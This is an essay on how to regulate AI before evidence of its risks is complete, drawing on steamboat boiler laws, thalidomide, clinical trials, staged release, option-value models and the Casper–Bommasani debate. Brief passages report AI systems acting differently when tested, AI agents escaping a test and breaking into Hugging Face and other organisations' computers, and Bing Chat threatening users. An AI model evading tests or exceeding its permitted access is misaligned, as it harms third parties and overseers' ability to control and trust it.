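Stanovsky and colleagues illustrate the last step with a talking toy that should refuse dangerous requests. In their example, the word "help" appears in the dangerous requests but not in the safe ones. A model could get a perfect score through shortcut learning, by refusing whenever it encounters "help". The score alone can't reveal this, but in use the model might refuse to help with homework and go along with a dangerous request that doesn't use the word.

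The researchers also tested 11 language models on 160 dangerous requests, each in 20 versions with small changes in formatting, such as capital letters. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points between versions, and for Mixtral 8x7B it varied by as much as 20. The models were fairly small or are now old, so the figures may not apply to the best current ones. The experiment also weakens the argument a little, because the researchers measured how much formatting matters by trying 20 versions, without knowing why it matters, and a regulator could do the same.

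Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that the law should depend on how people use a model, whatever its score. If a malfunction would be too serious, as with medical devices or border control, a person would have to oversee every decision. For games or spam filters, a warning label like those on cigarettes would be enough.

### What a random sample can show

Step 2 is too strong. A random sample supports a conclusion about the population it came from even if nobody knows what causes the results. Pollsters can estimate how people will vote without a theory of why they vote that way. A regulator could likewise estimate a model's failure rate from a random sample of real user requests.

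Stanovsky and colleagues reply that developers keep changing their models until one passes. Suppose a test has 100 questions and allows one failure. A model that fails 5% of the time has about a 4% chance of passing, but a developer who independently trains 50 such models has about an 85% chance that at least one will pass. This is a good objection to public benchmarks, but the regulator can avoid the problem by testing the final model on questions that no developer has used.

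Testing an AI system on new questions doesn't show how it will perform if conditions change, and drug trials have the same limit. People took aspirin for decades before anyone could explain how it relieves pain, and a trial can show that a drug works without explaining why. But a trial that leaves out pregnant women can't show the drug is safe in pregnancy. To find that out, researchers need another trial or enough understanding of the biology to predict the result.

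Sampling also fails if a system behaves differently when someone is testing it. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) gives an example from simulated evolution. The researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there. Korzekwa also argues that advanced AI can do harm before its release, in which case a check on the finished product comes too late. In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests, which supports this view.

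Stanovsky and colleagues concede that drugs and cars still cause harm despite regulation. They argue that scientists can use such harm to correct their causal theories, whereas deep learning has no theory to correct. Engineers can still learn something from failures without a theory. Waymo, for example, didn't need one to keep its cars off faster roads in places at risk of flooding. But it has repeatedly failed to keep them out of closed lanes, which suggests that repairs made without a theory are unreliable.

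### Steamboat boilers

The first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat happened in 1816, and for decades people disagreed about what caused such accidents. Some thought that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen exploded. In 1830 the US government agreed to pay for experiments at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society that promoted the mechanical arts. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes how the researchers watched steam form in a glass boiler and blew up other boilers in a quarry. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reports that they disproved the hydrogen theory. They also showed that a boiler could explode without a sudden rise in pressure.

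Congress passed its first boiler law, the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, in 1838. Inspectors had to examine steamboat boilers every six months and state whether they were "sound and fit for use", but the law did not specify a test. The boat's owner or captain paid the inspector $5 for each inspection. If a boiler burst, courts would presume negligence unless the owner could show otherwise.

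In 1852 the U.S. Congress passed a much more specific law for passenger steamers. For high-pressure boilers, it required:

- a yearly test in which inspectors filled the boiler with water at one and a half times its permitted working pressure;
- a limit on the working pressure, set at 110 pounds per square inch for a new boiler of standard size and quality;
- enough water to cover the flues, the hot tubes inside the boiler, whether or not the boat was moving;
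- pieces of metal alloy that would melt and let steam escape if the boiler got too hot.

Inspectors could also put one safety valve out of the crew's reach.

In an essay reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021), the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson writes that scientists did not understand how boilers generate steam until well after the middle of the nineteenth century. But people on the rivers knew that explosions often followed low water in the boiler. Most happened at or near docks, because the pumps that fed the boiler ran off the engine and stopped when the boat did. An official report to the U.S. Congress after the first law attributed part of the high accident rate on the western rivers to flues left uncovered by water. Congress could therefore require a constant water supply without waiting for a full theory of steam.

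Langlois and colleagues studied the effect of both laws on the western rivers. The table was calculated from their yearly figures.

| Period | Explosions per year | Travel per year (million person-miles) | Explosions per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–1838, before either law took effect | 7.9 | 374 | 21.1 |
| 1839–1852, under the first law | 10.8 | 1,205 | 9.0 |
| 1853–1860, under the second law | 5.9 | 2,594 | 2.3 |

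Explosions became more common under the first law, passed in 1838, but only because travel more than tripled. Explosions per mile fell by more than half. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard student paper, credits the two laws together with a dramatic fall in explosions. But safety had been improving since the 1820s, as builders and crews gained experience. When Langlois and colleagues accounted for this trend, as well as for crowding and the age of the boats, they found that the 1838 law had no measurable effect.

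The 1852 law reduced explosions. After it passed, there were about 65% fewer explosions per mile than the trend predicted (the natural logarithm of the rate was 1.049 lower, and e^−1.049 is 0.35). The standard error implies a 95% range from about 34% to 81%. When the researchers repeated the calculation as if the law had passed in 1848 or 1850, they found no significant effect.

The law may not account for all of the improvement in safety. Better pumps and glass water gauges spread at about the same time. In 1849 the government also printed 10,000 copies of a report that summarised the Franklin Institute's findings, which few people on the rivers had seen before. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than regulation did.

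Steamboats are therefore a good precedent for regulating with incomplete knowledge, but a weaker one for regulating with no theory. Inspectors did not need to know why boilers exploded, but their pressure test relied on simple mechanics: a boiler that withstands 165 pounds per square inch should also withstand 110. AI has no comparable rule, since the best models can solve very hard problems yet got some of the easy questions in Google DeepMind's test wrong.

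The 1852 law also led officials to back a device that failed. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes the Evans safety guard, which used a special alloy to warn the crew when a boiler overheated. The guard drew on some of the best science of the time, and by 1855 the Treasury had installed it on hundreds of steamboats. But chemists had trouble making a reliable alloy, and ships' engineers complained about false alarms and tied the guards down. Supervising inspectors had been careful not to write the guard into the rules, which made it easier to switch to simple tin plugs.

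### Drugs before and after thalidomide

Drug regulation is a better example of a rule that works without an explanation. Under a 1938 law, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could reject a new drug on safety grounds. Clarke's *50 Years Ago* reports that when a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States, Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved it. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, did not trust the company's safety data and asked for more, according to Global Health NOW. The company withdrew its application after it became clear that the drug caused severe birth defects.

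Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the market without knowing how it could harm a fetus, because the law put the burden of proof on the company and the evidence was poor. Scientists explained the mechanism only decades later. The protection was incomplete because the company had already distributed thalidomide to about 1,200 American doctors. Investigators tied 17 births of deformed infants in the US to the drug, compared with the thousands that the FDA associates with it in Western Europe.

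Stanovsky and colleagues use thalidomide as an example of ex ante regulation that failed for lack of proper measurement, and as a warning against relying on penalties afterwards. That reasonably describes what happened in Europe, but in the US a rule that applied before sale prevented most of the harm.

In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a drug works before selling it and to report serious side effects afterwards. Companies had to provide evidence from clinical trials but did not have to explain how the drug works. The FDA also reviewed older drugs under the new standard. According to the FDA's *The Long-Term Effects of the 1962 Drug Amendments*, about one-third of the new drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 were ineffective. This suggests that the earlier rule, which required only safety, had let many useless drugs through. It doesn't show how many useful drugs the stricter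 law delayed, which we would need to know to judge whether the law did more good than harm.

Drugs are easier to regulate this way than AI because an approved pill keeps the same chemical formula. An AI developer may update a model every few weeks, and requiring a full trial for each update would also delay fixes.

### Human approval

Regulators can require a person to approve high-stakes decisions without having a theory of neural networks, but the rule's value depends on how well people catch a machine's mistakes. Stanovsky and colleagues worry that reviewers will become a "rubber stamp" or ignore the model altogether. Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, cites research that found that inadequate training, interface problems and bungled handoffs are common when people are in charge of such systems.

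Human review of a machine's output can fail. In the Robert Williams case, the security contractor who was supposed to confirm the false face match added almost no independent evidence. People can also start to ignore a machine that is often wrong, as the steamboat engineers did when they tied down their safety guards. These cases don't show how often reviewers fail, but they suggest that a reviewer needs independent evidence and a machine that doesn't raise too many false alarms.

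Human review can add errors if a model is usually right. Suppose a model makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer catches 70 of the errors but also overrules 2% of the correct decisions, which adds 198 new errors. The total rises from 100 to 228. If the model got 1,000 decisions wrong, the same reviewer would reduce the total to 480. Human approval is therefore most useful for models that are too unreliable to work alone. A law that required human approval for every high-risk use might make some uses less safe, unless operators also measured their reviewers' performance, for example by inserting known errors to see which reviewers notice them.

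Physical limits on a machine work whether or not anyone is paying attention. Leveson's IEEE PSES essay describes the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose designers replaced the usual hardware safety devices with software checks. Between 1985 and 1987, several patients received massive overdoses, some of them fatal, and the manufacturer then added hardware protection. A hardware safety device has to prevent only one dangerous outcome, and engineers can test it without understanding the machine's software.

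### Randomised trials

A trial can test how well people and an AI system work together. Gommers and colleagues (2026) ran one on breast cancer screening in Sweden and published the results in *The Lancet* as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*. They randomly divided about 106,000 women into two groups. In one group, radiologists used AI to help read the scans. In the other, two radiologists read each scan without AI. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and false alarms were no more common with AI. Interim results had also shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to ecancer, a cancer news site.

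Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. The researchers could therefore attribute the difference to the AI-supported method without knowing how the software recognises a tumour. A trial can also show that the old method is better. That possibility partly answers Kaminski's criticism that risk regulation typically assumes people will adopt a technology despite its harms.

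The results apply to women like those in the trial and to the software and equipment the radiologists used. The chest X-ray system at Phu Tho lost much of its accuracy at a new hospital, so other countries have good reason to check the Swedish result locally. Rare outcomes are also hard to study. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but even with 106,000 women in the trial, this difference could have been due to chance. A trial of that size would probably miss a failure that affects one patient in 100,000.

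### Staged release

A regulator can also let a system into use gradually and loosen supervision as evidence accumulates. On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to "Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions" in Becker's Hospital Review, a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500. From then on, a doctor checks a weekly sample.

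A few hundred cases are too few to prove that the system is very safe. If the doctors find no serious errors in the first 100 cases, they can be 95% confident only that the serious error rate is below about 3%. After 500 cases without a serious error, that limit falls to about 0.6%. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 would have a 61% chance of not appearing in those 500 cases. These estimates hold only if the doctors would recognise every serious error.

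The pilot's safety therefore depends heavily on another restriction, which limits the system to a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A mistake with one of these is less likely to cause serious harm than a mistake with, for example, heart medication. Utah can accept more uncertainty about how often the system is wrong because it has limited what the system can do.

The weekly checks can reveal changes in the patients or the software, though not always quickly. Suppose the system treats 1,000 patients a week, a doctor checks 20 of them, and an update raises the error rate to 5%. About 50 patients would receive a wrong prescription in the first week, and the doctor would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one of those errors that week.

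## When is it rational to act before the evidence is in?

Utah can try out an AI prescriber before it has much evidence because it can easily end the pilot. Stopping is much harder once millions of people or businesses depend on a system. A government that waits for good evidence may have little ability to act on it by the time it arrives.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

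Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that one of Collingridge's examples was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution they would cause. Today the pollution is easy to measure, but so much else depends on cars that changing them is slow and expensive.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would solve the problem. He recommended decisions that let people discover mistakes quickly and undo them cheaply. According to Genus and Stirling, he also advised keeping several technologies available and preferring many small units to a few large ones.

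Croy objects that this advice requires forecasts too, because a developer can't decide how much to spend on monitoring and spare options without some idea of how likely and how serious the mistakes will be. This is a good objection to making every technology easy to correct regardless of cost, but it matters less when a precaution is cheap. Replit, for example, didn't need a precise forecast to see that it should keep its AI agent away from customers' live databases.

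The dilemma is also not universal. Edward Parson, an environmental law professor, treats it as a real tension but not an inevitable one (Parson, *Social Control of Technological Risks*). Regulators made cars cleaner after millions of them were on the road, and flying has become extremely safe. Parson finds that societies have managed risks best when the way a technology causes harm is already familiar, when a few competent organisations run it with many layers of protection, or when the risk comes from research that funders can halt. They have done worse when scientists had only just discovered how the harm occurs, when the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or when a single name covers many different things.

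Parson lists AI among the technologies with that last problem, but some kinds of AI look more manageable than others. Robotaxis cause familiar kinds of harm and belong to a few companies, so it is probably safe for regulators to learn as they go. General-purpose agents are harder to manage because their risks depend on what millions of users ask them to do.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) argues that the case for intervening may even get weaker with time. In a pandemic, closing borders works best before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. The comparison fits AI failures that spread quickly between connected systems, but it fits less well when one company can get a working repair to all the copies of its software in a few days.

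### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is the idea that governments should act before the science is certain. It has many versions, which *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) divides into weak and strong.

Under a weak version of the precautionary principle, uncertainty does not justify inaction. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed not to use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein considers this obviously right, since people buy smoke alarms without being certain they will have a fire.

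Under the strong version that Sunstein attacks, governments must regulate any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Other versions fall in between. Sunstein cites four that the law professor Richard Stewart distinguished:

- Uncertainty should not prevent regulation of an activity that might do substantial harm.
- Regulators should limit an activity to some margin below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm.
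- People whose activity might do substantial harm should have to use the best available technology, unless they can show that the risk is negligible.
- Regulators should prohibit such an activity, unless the people behind it can show that the risk is negligible.

Sunstein objects to strong precaution mainly because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. Strict drug testing protects patients from dangerous drugs but also delays drugs that would have saved lives. A ban on nuclear power may lead to more coal burning. Expensive limits on arsenic in tap water may drive people to dig private wells that contain more arsenic. Restricting robotaxis raises the same problem, since people would then do more of the driving. Sunstein thinks strong precaution seems to favor a clear choice only because people ignore some of the risks.

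Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that Sunstein has picked an extreme version that few people defend. For Sachs, strong precaution means that regulation is the default when a product poses a serious threat, and the maker must show why it should not apply. Legislators decide what the maker has to show, which could be that the benefits outweigh the risks. Until the maker does so, the default could be a warning or a partial restriction instead of a ban. US drug approval already puts this burden on makers, and the FDA still approves new drugs.

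This answers the charge of paralysis, because a rule about who must prove what always gives some result. The worry about lost benefits remains, since a high standard of proof will still keep some good products off the market. Sachs accepts that the principle should not govern every risk.

Shifting the burden of proof is a bigger step for AI than for drugs, because a drug company can meet that burden by running a trial. If Stanovsky and colleagues are right that no test can show how a deep learning system will behave in unfamiliar conditions, then requiring an AI company to prove general safety amounts to a ban. Legislators could instead require something a company can show, such as good results in a trial at the hospitals that will use the system. The choice of standard therefore matters at least as much as who must meet it.

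Sunstein suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence might justify disclosure, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. This is sensible, but it leaves open whether a regulator should allow a product while the research is going on.

### The value of waiting

Economists approach this question through option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until people know more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, analysed it in 1974. If a project can't be undone and better information is coming, it can be worth postponing even if it is worth doing on average.

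Suppose an AI system would bring benefits worth 5 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that it has a hidden flaw, which would cause damage *H* once the system is in wide use. If anyone finds the flaw, use stops after the first period. For simplicity, benefits and harms count the same in either period.

Deploying now brings 5 in the first period, minus an average loss of 0.1 × *H*. In the second period, there is a 90% chance that the system has no flaw and brings another 5, which is worth 4.5 on average. The total is

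5 − 0.1*H* + 4.5 = 9.5 − 0.1*H*

The value of waiting depends on how people would learn about the flaw. Suppose first that the truth will come out by the second period anyway, for example through laboratory research. Then someone who waits will deploy only a sound system, which is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Deploying now is better if

9.5 − 0.1*H* > 4.5, or *H* < 50

If *H* is 60, waiting is worth 4.5 on average and deploying now is worth 3.5. Waiting gives up 5 in the first period but avoids an average loss of 6. A simple comparison of benefits and losses would still favour deploying now, because its average value is positive.

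Now suppose that only deployment can reveal the flaw. Someone who waits knows no more in the second period than in the first. Deploying at that point would be worth 5 − 0.1*H*, which is negative if *H* is above 50, so it would be better never to deploy at all. (If *H* is below 50, deploying now is better than deploying later, because it adds a period of use.) The comparison is therefore with zero, and deploying now is better if

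9.5 − 0.1*H* > 0, or *H* < 95

With *H* at 60, deploying is now the right decision. It brings an average loss of 1 in the first period but reveals whether the system is safe, which allows an average gain of 4.5 in the second.

The calculation so far assumes that people can stop using the system once someone finds a flaw. If they can't, a flawed system does the same damage again in the second period while still bringing its benefit of 5. Deploying now is then worth 2 × (5 − 0.1*H*), or 10 − 0.2*H*. Comparing this with 4.5 and with zero gives the right-hand column of the table.

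| Deploy now if *H* is below | Use can stop | Use can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| The truth comes out anyway | 50 | 27.5 |
| Only deployment reveals it | 95 | 50 |

The threshold is lower when harm is irreversible, which favours delay, and higher when people learn about a system by using it, which favours deployment. Each effect holds with or without the other. People who agree about how dangerous a system is may therefore disagree about whether to wait, only because they disagree about how anyone would discover the danger.

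The thresholds also depend heavily on the 10% chance of a flaw. If it were 20%, the figures in the left-hand column would fall from 50 and 95 to 25 and 45. For most AI systems nobody knows this probability even roughly, so the calculation is more useful for finding out what a decision depends on than for making it.

### Two models of adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this kind of reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have very harmful uses. If so, sectors that have adopted it will want to switch back, but some will be unable to. A sector should adopt when

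extra output today > *µ* × *λ* × *η* × loss from being stuck

Here *µ* is the current estimated probability that a disaster will ever come, *λ* is the rate at which it would arrive, and *η* is the chance that a sector can't switch back. The loss from being stuck includes, for every future year, the old technology's output and the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output. As time passes without a disaster, *µ* falls and the new technology pulls further ahead, so more sectors should adopt it.

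In their numerical example, *µ* starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors would be stuck. The damage is between one and five times a sector's output. Without a disaster, *µ* falls to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, every sector should have adopted the new one only after about 40 years. Their formula implies that no sector should adopt it for roughly the first 18 years.

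If the new technology grows by 3.8%, full adoption takes even longer, almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for this surprising result. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and if most of its benefits lie far in the future, a short delay sacrifices relatively little. When the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth instead favours faster adoption.

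The long delays come largely from assuming that a stuck sector stays stuck forever and that the damage keeps growing. The example discounts future values by 4% a year, so damage that grows by 2.6% a year adds up to about 71 times its first year's amount (1 ÷ 0.014), and damage that grows by 3.8% adds up to 500 times that amount (1 ÷ 0.002). If people could replace a harmful system within ten years, the loss would be far smaller and the case for delay far weaker. Acemoglu and Lensman advise caution in interpreting their conclusions.

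They also find that companies will adopt too early if they bear only part of the damage. A tax that varied by sector could correct this. A uniform tax can delay adoption but can't change which sectors adopt first, which matters if the sectors that would harm society most would suffer the least damage themselves. The government could instead bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date. It would need to know roughly which sectors those are, as the EU had to when it listed high-risk uses in the AI Act.

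Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reaches a different policy conclusion by changing one assumption. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how many sectors use the technology, which Gans calls "lab learning". Gans instead assumes that harm becomes visible only through use. In his model, if a technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it.

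Gans finds that if adoption is reversible, the best policy is to adopt fully at once or not at all. Full adoption can be right even for someone who expects a loss in the first period, as in the worked case when *H* is between 50 and 95. If adoption is irreversible, the need to learn makes an optimist more cautious, while a pessimist may adopt a little to find out more.

A limited trial can then be better than either deploying to everyone or never deploying. In the worked case with *H* at 50, learning only by use and no way to stop, both of those options are worth zero on average. Suppose instead that half of the users get the system first. This halves both the benefits and the damage in that period and gives a 50% chance of revealing a flaw. If nobody finds one, the other half get the system too.

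| Outcome | Probability | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 90% | 2.5 + 5 = 7.5 |
| Flaw found, so use stays at half | 5% | −22.5 − 22.5 = −45 |
| Flaw missed, so use expands | 5% | −22.5 − 45 = −67.5 |

The average is about 1.1, so the trial is worth running. Acemoglu and Lensman also accept that experiments in a few sectors may make sense if early use helps people learn.

The model that fits AI better depends on the failure. A hospital could have checked Epic's first sepsis model against its own patient records before showing staff any alerts, so waiting would have had value. Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes, however, was discovered on the road. Gans expects laboratory tests to work worst where a system changes how people behave, as a chatbot in schools might.

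Both models depend on someone paying attention. Waiting has option value only if researchers study the system in the meantime; otherwise the pause is a loss. Learning by use requires people to notice failures and report them, but OpenAI took almost two months to notice that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website. Anyone who accepts Gans's argument for deploying sooner therefore has a strong reason to support compulsory monitoring and reporting.

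### Rules that lawmakers can undo

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock warn that governments that act too early may lock in badly designed rules. A rule can be hard to remove because companies that have already paid to comply with it may not want new competitors to avoid that cost.

Suppose a testing rule costs companies 2 per period and has a 30% chance of preventing harm worth 5 per period. On average it prevents 1.5, so it loses 0.5 in the first period. If lawmakers learn during that period whether the rule works, and repeal it if it doesn't, the second period is worth 0.3 × (5 − 2) = 0.9 on average, and the rule is worth 0.4 overall. If they can't repeal it, it loses 1 over the two periods. So a rule that would be a mistake if it were permanent can be worth trying if it is easy to repeal.

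Parson similarly concludes that governments that regulate under deep uncertainty must be able to tighten or loosen the controls later. That would mean giving more power to technical agencies, which can act faster than a legislature but are less accountable to voters.

One way lawmakers can make a law easier to revise is to add a sunset clause, which ends the law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The US ban on assault weapons, passed in 1994, expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. But 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress made 14 of them permanent a few months later. Two cases are too few to show how often legislatures renew such laws, or whether they look at the evidence when they do.

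A sunset clause also favours the rule's opponents, who only have to block the vote to renew it. If a rule is expensive to follow and expires in two years, some companies may try to wait it out. These problems are smaller for a reporting rule, because the reports can provide the evidence for renewing it.

Under a scheduled review, the law stays in force while officials reconsider it, so a useful rule doesn't lapse by accident. California's SB 53, for example, requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but lawmakers can ignore the recommendations.

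Kolt and colleagues found that four prominent AI frameworks, from NIST, China, the Biden administration and the EU, could all change over time, but that none specified what information should lead to a change. They don't necessarily see this as a defect, since detailed rules can't anticipate everything. Two have since changed considerably. President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order in January 2025, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules in July 2026. So AI rules are not always hard to reverse, but neither change was a response to measurements of how often AI systems fail.

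A trigger set in advance would tie the change to such measurements. Utah's pilot already loosens supervision at set points, but these depend only on the number of patients. The state could also require doctors to go back to approving every prescription if they found three or more serious errors in 500 checked cases. This trigger would have about a 1% chance of going off if the true rate of serious errors were 1 in 1,000, and about an 88% chance if it were 1 in 100.

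Agreeing on the threshold beforehand makes it harder for either side to change it after a bad week. But the trigger works only if the people counting errors have no reason to overlook the third one, so an independent doctor would be a better choice than an employee of the company that makes the system.

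## What do advocates of early regulation and of waiting say about AI?

Lawmakers often have to decide about AI before they have good evidence on its risks. Bengio and colleagues say this "evidence dilemma" arises because AI capabilities change quickly, but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about how those capabilities affect society. Their own review illustrates the problem. It came out in February 2026, covered evidence published before December 2025, and concluded that current systems could not yet escape human control in a way that left people no clear way to regain it. Five months later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI could still shut them down, so the conclusion may have been right, but few readers of the review would have expected such an attack so soon.

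The review makes no policy recommendations. Its contributors include Stephen Casper, Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who have taken different sides on what lawmakers should do. They seem to disagree more about how much evidence lawmakers need before making a rule than about the facts.

The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) mentions two kinds of policy that might ease the dilemma. One requires specific safeguards once new evidence of a risk appears, so a product stays available until someone finds a problem. The other requires developers to provide evidence of safety before release.

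### Is the evidence biased?

Casper and colleagues argue that lawmakers who wait for evidence will neglect some risks, because the available evidence is not a fair sample of the harm AI could do.

Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also hard to measure. Developers can fairly easily train a language model not to insult a group of people, but the model may still associate that group with worse jobs or traits. Casper and colleagues cite a study by Ren and colleagues, which found that many safety tests mostly reflected how capable a model was in general.

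A good record can also be weak evidence that a disaster won't happen in the future. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986. Nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% per flight (at the 95% confidence level).

Money may influence research too. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point received funding from large technology companies or worked for them. Such ties could bias research, but the figure doesn't measure how much or in which direction. Companies may benefit from exaggerating some dangers. In Lawfare, law professor Kate Klonick argued that OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack also served as an advertisement for its models' capabilities.

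Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for more evidence with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and a 1990 paper that called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. Members of Congress used similar language in 2024 to oppose an AI safety bill in California.

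The comparison is only partly convincing. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco industry was casting doubt on strong evidence. The evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe is much more indirect, and people may be right to ask for more of it, whatever their motives. The comparison is a better argument for compulsory disclosure, because tobacco and oil companies knew more about the harm they caused than they told the public.

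### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner.

They apply the same distinction to rules that cover only models above a certain cost or amount of computing power. These thresholds are poor measures of danger. A badly chosen one can keep a harmless product off the market if crossing it triggers a ban, but it only creates some paperwork for the company if crossing it triggers registration.

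They propose 15 goals for process regulation:

| Purpose | Goals |
|---|---|
| Oversight | Government institutes that study AI risks; registration of the most advanced models |
| Documents about the model | Its intended behaviour and basic facts; computing power used; security measures; shutdown procedures |
| Documents about risk | Internal risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; monitoring reports after release |
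| Accountability | Access to these documents for authorities and, in redacted form, the public; court powers to compare a company's documents with its competitors'; protection for whistleblowers; incident reports |
| Tracing | Labels on AI-generated content |

In February 2025, by their count, the EU had fully met nine of these goals and the United States one.

Most of the goals concern documents because companies otherwise have a reason not to write risks down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible design flaw could help the other side in a lawsuit. If the law required risk assessments and courts could compare them, a company that looked for risks less carefully than its competitors would be in a worse position.

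One of the two objections they consider is that the goals would burden developers too much. They reply that large developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to take the most demanding steps, including risk assessments. This is a good answer for those companies, but not for a small developer that has made no such promise.

The other objection is that the reports would lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. However, lawmakers can misread reports. Compulsory reporting will probably increase the number of known incidents even if AI systems fail no more often than before.

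### What the EU's privacy law cost

California's reporting law took effect only in January 2026, so it is too early to measure its costs well. The closest available evidence may be research on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. The GDPR imposes procedural duties, such as keeping records and assessing risks, and also limits how companies can use personal data.

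Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the lost apps probably had few users. But developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed, so when they launch fewer apps, fewer succeed.

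Small companies may suffer most from such a law. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) examined more than 27,000 websites. A week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors, which made the market about 17% more concentrated. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, so an early estimate would have overstated the lasting harm.

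Other studies found benefits. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, found that a company collecting data from travel websites could observe 12.5% fewer consumers after the GDPR took effect, which suggests that many people used their new right to refuse. Godinho de Matos and Adjerid (2022), in *Consumer Consent and Firm Targeting After GDPR*, found that a large telecom provider's customers allowed more uses of their data once the company asked in the way the law required, and that its sales rose. None of these four studies puts a monetary value on privacy, so they can't show whether the GDPR was worth its cost.

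The research suggests that process regulation is not always cheap, especially when it covers small companies. This finding is more relevant to the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, which can apply to small providers, than to California's law, which covers only developers of very large models.

### How much evidence should a costly rule need?

In September 2024, during the dispute over the California bill, 17 researchers published a short statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard", because a major law could do more harm than good if lawmakers don't understand the risk. They did not define either phrase, but a ban on a type of model would presumably be highly committal, while a duty to report incidents probably would not.

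They also suggested a blueprint that specifies in advance how governments should respond to particular developments, such as a dangerous new capability or a demonstrated harm. People who disagree about whether a development will happen can still agree on how to respond if it does.

Casper and colleagues find the statement too vague to act on. For example, its first milestone is a taxonomy of AI risks, but researchers had arguably already produced one. They also point out that five of the 17 signatories had AI company ties that the statement did not originally mention. A note added in October 2024 acknowledged that several had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. The statement should have disclosed these ties, but they don't make its argument wrong.

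In practice, the two groups disagreed mostly about transparency rules. Bommasani and colleagues wanted more research on which models such rules should cover, because they saw "no solid evidence" for the existing thresholds. Casper and colleagues would adopt a rough threshold now, because they thought a mistake would do little harm.

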